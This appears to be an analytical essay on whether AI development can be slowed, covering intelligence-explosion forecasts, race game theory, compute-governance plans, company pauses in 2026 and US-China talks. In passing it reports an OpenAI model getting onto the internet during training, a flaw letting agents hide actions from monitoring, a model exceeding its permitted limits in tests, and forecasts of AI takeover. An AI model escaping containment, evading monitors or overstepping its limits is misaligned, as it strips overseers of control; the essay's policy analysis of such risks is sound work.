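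Several things might slow this process. Experiments need computers, and if better models require ever larger experiments, a growing workforce will spend its time waiting for results. Training a new model can take three months or more, so the third doubling in the example couldn't happen in 2.5 months unless researchers found a way to improve an existing model. Some tasks may also be hard to automate. Chan and colleagues describe the evidence on these points as mixed or missing, and say AI's effect on research hasn't yet reached the level needed to start an explosion.

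In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), published the day before the paper came out, the futurist Ramez Naam argued that no explosion is near. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises his case that AI can still automate only short pieces of research and that further progress will need exponentially more computers and money. He also saw no sign that progress was getting faster. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas add that ideas in AI research are probably becoming harder to find.

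They may well be right that ideas get harder to find and still be wrong about the explosion. In the example with *r* at 1.5, each doubling takes 59% more work than the last, but the workforce grows by 100%. The disagreement is therefore about whether *r* is above or below 1 and whether computers run short first. Better data from the companies could help settle it.

The psychologist Steven Pinker objects to the idea of superintelligence itself. He argues that any intelligent system is good at some problems and not others, and can learn about the world only by observing and experimenting. Scott Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replies that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, and that if this continues, AI will eventually surpass humans. This is a fair answer to Pinker's first point but not to his second. However clever an AI is, a ten-year study of a drug's side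 effects takes ten years. But an AI trying to improve software can run its experiments on a computer, so Pinker's second point is less reassuring about AI research than about medicine.

Evidence published in November 2026 weakens one of Naam's arguments. METR found that research progress inside Anthropic had sped up in late 2025, for reasons other than faster growth in training compute. It guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Noahpinion cautions that METR relied on Anthropic's own measure of capability and on data that outsiders can't see. Even if METR is right, AI can speed up research without each gain producing a larger one.

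Several forecasters expected faster progress after reading the report. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that the chance that an AI will be able to fully automate AI research in 2027 is not far below 50%. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks it more likely than not. Mowshowitz disagrees and worries that some people are overreacting. Christiano now expects very rapid progress and thinks that AI systems could take over within six to twelve months. He described a takeover only as a possibility, so if none has happened by the end of 2027, that won't prove there was no danger. But if AI research hasn't become much faster by then either, his next warning will deserve less weight.

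## Can the pace of AI development be changed?

In 2023 and 2024 a US Senate subcommittee held six hearings on the oversight of AI. Sam Altman told the senators that his industry could do the world significant harm, and the chairman, Senator Richard Blumenthal, thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away. Some experts had called for a pause, but Blumenthal said, "I don't think it's going to happen."

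In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) sorted about 15 hours of testimony into themes and found that many speakers treated AI development as unavoidable. William Dally of Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, said the genie was already out of the bottle, because anyone can read the algorithms and send the software anywhere instantly. Senator Cory Booker used the same image.

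Leach is openly critical of the AI industry, and another researcher might have picked out different themes. Not every witness shared the belief. Two witnesses, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, had signed a 2023 letter asking AI companies to pause their most advanced training for at least six months. But Leach counts 10 industry representatives among 16 witnesses (elsewhere she gives the total as 21), and several senators repeated what the industry told them.

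Dally was right that nobody can recall software that is already public. The next generation of models is different because a company needs tens of thousands of chips to train one, and chips, unlike software, can't be sent over the internet. Blumenthal said only that a pause would not happen. This was a prediction about what people like him would do, since he was one of the few people in the country who could have proposed a law to bring one about.

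Leach also notices that the witnesses called AI unstoppable while warning that heavy regulation would hold it back. Both claims can be true only if AI is unstoppable worldwide but easy to stop in the United States. This is the race argument, which says that a less careful rival will keep going if America slows down.

Fatalism about AI extends beyond its makers. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, compared people who fear extinction, people who want to accelerate AI, and critics who focus on present harms such as surveillance. They concluded that all three groups present AI's path as predetermined. This seems too strong for the first group, since they report that it wants an international halt, which it must therefore think is possible. Oldenburg and Papyshev also cite a 2022 study of policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany, which found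 that all four countries described AI as inevitable.

Experts who know the policy options can be pessimistic too. For *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues questioned 29 European specialists in mid-2024. The specialists tended to think the policies they found most desirable, such as giving citizens more say, were less likely and less feasible. The sample is small, and the questions weren't mainly about pace.

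### Is it really a race?

Katja Grace of AI Impacts examined the race argument in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), a few weeks after the release of ChatGPT. Grace began with an ordinary arms race between two countries. Each can spend 1 unit on weapons, and a country that ends up with more weapons than its rival takes everything the rival owns, worth 10. If the rival holds back, a country gains 9 by building. If the rival builds, the country loses 1 by building too and 10 by holding back. Each country therefore does better by building, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither built.

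Now suppose that if anyone builds, there is an even chance of destroying everything both countries own. Your expected gains and losses become:

| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 0 | −10 |
| You build | −1 | −6 |

Each country now does best by copying its rival, so if it can be sure that the other will hold back, it has no reason to build.

We can work out from Grace's numbers how dangerous the technology has to be for this to happen. Let *p* be the chance of destruction. Building while your rival holds back gives you

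9 × (1 − *p*) − 11 × *p* = 9 − 20*p*,

which is worth having only if *p* is below 45%. If your rival builds, you lose 10 by holding back and 1 + 10*p* by building, so you should build too unless *p* is above 90%. Between 45% and 90%, you should copy your rival.

These numbers are based on the assumption that extinction is no worse than conquest. If extinction is ten times as bad, the lower limit falls from 45% to about 8%, while the upper limit stays at 90%, because a rival who builds puts you in danger whatever you do. So if two governments both put the risk at 20%, each would prefer to hold back if it could check that the other was doing the same, but would have reason to race if it couldn't.

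The race argument is therefore strongest when the danger is small or when nobody can verify an agreement. At the hearings, people used it as a reason not to seek an agreement at all, but that conclusion follows only if the danger is small.

Even a country whose rival is certain to race may do better by working on safety than by racing. In another of Grace's examples, AI built without safety work has a 7% chance of causing doom and a 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future. The rival would spoil a good outcome 5% of the time, and the country never would. If both race, each has an even chance of winning. If the country puts everything into safety, it is certain to lose, but its rival gets half the benefit of that safety work.

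A rough calculation that counts only the best outcome gives a side about an 84% chance if it races and about an 88% chance if it works on safety. Racing would be better if the rival got less than about a sixth of the benefit. Grace uses her models to show that the answer depends on numbers that people seldom mention when they talk about a race, and she doesn't claim that the models are accurate.

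### What governments could control

AI developers need chips, electricity, skilled researchers and better algorithms, and governments can influence some of these more easily than others. A few factories make nearly all the advanced AI chips. These factories depend on a handful of suppliers for memory and for the machines that print circuits on silicon, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced machines. Most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres, which are hard to hide because they are big and use a lot of electricity.

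The United States already uses its control over chip sales to influence the pace of AI abroad. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that the country would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). If a government withholds chips to hold back a rival, it can't consistently claim that nobody can affect how fast AI develops.

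Algorithms are harder to control because they are ideas, but scientists have sometimes kept ideas back. Around 1940, physicists who feared helping Germany submitted nuclear research papers to journals to establish who had made a discovery first, but asked the editors to delay publication. Grace suggests AI researchers could do something similar. Many AI companies already keep their best methods secret for commercial reasons, though this slows their competitors more than it slows the companies themselves.

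### How governments could lose their chance

In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett (2026) asks whether governments will still be able to restrain AI if they decide to in a few years' time. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours a halt to the most dangerous AI development.

He starts with a plan in which governments would ban any training run that used more than a certain amount of computing power. To enforce the ban, they would move all large groups of AI chips into data centres that inspectors could monitor, and track new chips from the factory. They would also restrict research into ways of training powerful models with less computing power. The United States and China would inspect each other. People could keep using existing models.

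The plan concentrates on training because that is when AI is easiest to find. A company may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train a frontier model, but anyone who has the finished model can run it on a few. The largest published models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

Barnett describes 15 ways such a plan could become unworkable, several of which involve chips. Smugglers leave no sales records, governments may stockpile chips before a ban, and armies may refuse to let foreign inspectors into their data centres. If enough chips are unaccounted for, someone could train a dangerous model in secret.

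The limit on computing power could also stop working, because developers are learning to train one model across many small, separate groups of chips and keep finding more efficient methods. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If a dangerous model would take 100,000 chips to train today, 100 chips would be enough in about six years at the low estimate, or about 20 months at the high one. A ban that lasts longer than a few months therefore has to cover some research as well as chips.

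The plan becomes much harder to enforce once somebody has trained a dangerous model. The developer might promise to delete it, but nobody knows how to prove that every copy is gone, because training spreads copies over many machines. Inspectors would then have to monitor how people use chips as well as how they train models, including small groups of chips that the original plan ignores.

The remaining obstacles are political. People may come to depend on AI so much that they oppose any limits on it, companies may lobby against limits, and a war between the United States and China would rule out mutual inspection.

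Barnett rates five of the 15 developments as almost impossible to reverse, including more efficient algorithms, which nobody can make researchers forget, and the release of a dangerous model. He rates six as difficult to reverse and four as reversible. The reversible ones include company lobbying and governments' refusal to accept inspectors, which a new president could end. Both are among the reasons people most often give for thinking a slowdown is hopeless.

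The United States and the Soviet Union set a precedent for the inspections he has in mind when they let each other's inspectors into nuclear sites, although neither trusted the other. But counting missiles is easier than finding out what a chip is calculating, and the methods for checking chips are still prototypes.

Barnett admits that nobody can say where the point of no return is, so he concludes that governments should prepare early. He wants them to track chips, keep chip-making in a few places, develop monitoring equipment and require companies to report what their models can do. He expects these steps to cost little compared with a halt. Even so, a university that now buys its own chips might have to rent them from a large company, giving that company more control over who can do research.

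He counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it can do a substantial part of the work of creating a directly harmful successor. Anthropic's systems already led about a quarter of its AI research in August 2026. If such systems meet his definition, governments may already have missed the easiest time to act.

### What the companies tried in 2026

Anthropic made a pause less likely in February 2026 when it dropped its pledge to stop development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

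The summer's break-ins led OpenAI and Anthropic to pause some of their work. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. It also delayed its largest planned run until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra* (2026). In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, Anthropic wrote that it had stopped outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training exercises for several weeks.

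On 12 September Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate how fast they advance, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, which it could do without anyone else's agreement, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Many employees of AI companies have also supported a slowdown.

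Eight days later, one of OpenAI's models got onto the internet during training. By 25 September the company had paused training of its most capable models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October. The pause lasted between six and eleven days, depending on when one starts counting. During it, OpenAI had teams of AI agents look for ways out of their restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found.

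This made OpenAI's systems safer but did not guarantee that they were safe. On 22 October the evaluators METR and Redwood Research described a weakness that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed every flaw that affected the safeguards on its public products, but the evaluators had not checked the fixes.

OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its permitted limits in tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). This changed the release date but not the pace of research, because a company can still use an unreleased model to develop the next one.

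### Why one company's pause changes so little

The pace of AI development depends on the leading company, but that company can delay progress by no more than its lead, unless its rivals also hold back. Suppose it is three months ahead of the next company. A two-week pause would delay the most advanced model by two weeks, but a year-long pause would delay it by only three months, because a competitor would overtake the company. Anthropic's new policy makes some sense for this reason, but if every company adopts it, only a company with a clear lead will ever pause.

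Epoch AI, a research group, combines the results of many tests into a single index of AI capability. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. That is a rise of about 16 points a year, compared with Epoch's estimated trend of 14 points a year since September 2024, so AI progress had not slowed by then.

The index can't tell us whether the pauses failed, because OpenAI had done most of the work on Astra before them. They were also too short to show up. At 14 points a year, a two-week delay amounts to

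14 × 2/52 ≈ 0.5 points,

and two editions of Epoch's own tables differ by almost that much for one older model. The companies designed the pauses to repair their security, so it would be unfair to judge them as attempts to slow the field. They do show that a company can stop its most valuable work within days and start again without collapsing.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed

Only governments can bind every company in a country, and the American government has chosen not to. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board committees. The accord is voluntary, and none of those measures limits how fast the companies may develop AI.

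Trump and Xi Jinping have moved a little further on sharing information. In September, they agreed to create a channel for warning each other about AI dangers (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). They also agreed to hold talks, which were due to take place by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Bessent said on 10 November that the two countries expected to compare ways of testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

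Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). They still disagree over chip exports (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*), and they expect to meet again in Miami in December.

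None of this slows development. At the Shenzhen summit, Trump said that the United States would not allow anything to "control or stifle" the technology, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Xi has called for more international cooperation, but he also wants other countries to use open-source AI models, which anyone can download. Wider access may be fairer to poor countries, but it would make Barnett's plan harder to carry out, because nobody can recall a model after thousands of people have copied it.

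Still, Barnett recommends that rivals begin by exchanging information, and the United States and China have started to do so. Grace pointed out in 2022 that if only fear of China keeps the United States from slowing down, China could propose that both slow down. Neither government has publicly tested the other with such a proposal. Until one does, we can't tell whether the race argument describes what the other side intends or only what each side guesses.

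### Did people dismiss slowing AI too quickly?

Grace wrote her essay because people who feared that AI might kill everyone were willing to spend decades making it safe, yet seemed to consider slowing it down absurdly ambitious. She thought both were hard and found it strange to rule out only one. She called her own support for slowing AI a tentative guess.

Grace argues that people often leave valuable technologies undeveloped. American regulators prevented human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Even without a ban, useful inventions can go undeveloped for years. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn penicillin into a drug until 1939. Grace concludes that economic forces are weaker than people think. The penicillin example supports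 this only in part, because no company in 1928 had seen a rival make billions from antibiotics, whereas every AI company has watched its competitors grow.

She also argues that people can coordinate without a world government. If AI is likely to kill the people who build it, they will lose interest once they understand this, just as people don't need a treaty to stop them from eating sand. If they disagree about the danger, public disapproval and similar laws in different countries may still discourage them.

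She guessed that convincing the ten most important leaders of AI laboratories would be enough for a decent slowdown. In 2026, Amodei and Altman both said publicly that the industry should pace itself, and the result so far has been some short pauses and a promise to admit evaluators. This is only a partial test of her guess, since it involves two leaders and a few months, but it seems that persuading leaders of the danger isn't enough when each is waiting for the others.

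### Four objections

The most common objection to slowing AI development is that careful developers would slow down and careless ones would take the lead. This is a good argument against a long pause by one company or a group of the most careful ones, but a much weaker one against a rule that covers every company that can afford to build a frontier model. Such a rule is also easier to write because there are few of these companies. A country acting alone faces the same problem as a company, though it can safely give up part of any lead it has.

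A more technical objection is that unused computing power would build up during a freeze. Suppose the largest training run normally grows fourfold each year, and governments freeze its size for two years while factories keep making chips. When the freeze ends, a company could immediately start a run 16 times larger. People would have had no chance to learn from the models in between, so the sudden jump might be more dangerous than steady progress.

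Governments could raise the limit in stages instead of lifting it all at once, or limit chip production too. Companies would also have less reason to buy chips they couldn't use. But this works only if governments are still in control when the freeze ends. If an agreement collapsed because one side cheated, the jump would come at a particularly bad time. Grace takes seriously the related view that steady progress is safer, and thinks the argument could go either way.

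Some people object that a delay only postpones the harm. This would be true if nobody used the extra time. Suppose that researchers have a 10% chance each year of finding a reliable way to control advanced AI. If it arrives in five years, the chance that they will have found one is

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%.

If it arrives in seven years, the chance is about 52%. Grace adds that a year is long enough for public opinion or relations between countries to change. Postponing a disaster also gives everyone alive some extra years, which most people would value.

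How much a slowdown helps researchers depends on when it happens. If they can learn to control advanced AI only by studying systems close to it, two years gained now are less useful than two years gained just before AI becomes dangerous. This seems to be a reason to wait, but by Barnett's argument waiting is risky, because governments may no longer be able to slow AI by then. They could reduce that risk by acting now to build the means of slowing AI, without using them yet.

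The last objection is that slowing AI delays its benefits. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would cost 6 million lives. Counting only people alive today, that price would be worth paying if the delay lowered the chance of human extinction by more than

6 million ÷ 8 billion = 0.075 percentage points.

The right pace for AI development, as for other risky technologies, depends on the size of the danger and on how much people learn while they wait. Someone who puts the danger at 10% could easily believe that a year of preparation could reduce it enough to justify the delay, but someone who puts it at one in a million would have to conclude that the delay would cause deaths without any real benefit.

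Delay may do less harm than these figures suggest. Under Barnett's plan, doctors and scientists could keep using existing models, and Grace thinks that narrower systems could provide many of the medical benefits. She is less convincing when she dismisses the worry that a pause might never end. Italy went decades without nuclear power, which shows that a temporary fear can lead to a lasting restriction.

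### How AI compares with technologies that people held back

The conditions that helped restraint to hold in the past give a rough idea of the prospects for AI.

| Condition | Does AI meet it? |
|---|---|
| The work needs scarce materials or large, visible plants | Yes for training frontier models, no for running a finished one |
| Outsiders can check | Partly. They can find large data centres but can't yet reliably tell what the chips are doing |
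| Few people stand to profit from it yet | No. Companies already earn billions and have invested far more |
| Those who could do the work think it wrong or too risky | Partly. Many say that it is too risky, but most continue |
| Whoever can refuse gains little by agreeing | Mostly no. Company heads expect profits and governments expect power |
| Something else meets the same need | Partly. Existing models help many users, but not a government that fears a rival's better ones |

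The third row is consistent with Maas's view that AI's benefits come too soon for restraint to be easy. That row probably also shows the greatest difference between AI and recombinant DNA in 1974.

Nuclear weapons are a more useful comparison, because governments wanted them badly. Advanced chips, like enriched uranium, are hard to make. But a stolen model, unlike a stolen bomb, can be copied any number of times. Nuclear restraint also worked mainly on countries that didn't yet have the bomb, whereas slowing frontier AI would require those in the lead to restrain themselves.

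The conditions in the table can change. Better monitoring equipment would make AI easier to check, while more efficient algorithms would make it harder by reducing the need for large data centres. An agreement between the United States and China to count each other's largest data centres would be a modest early test. It wouldn't slow either country, but they are unlikely to agree on a limit if they can't agree to this.
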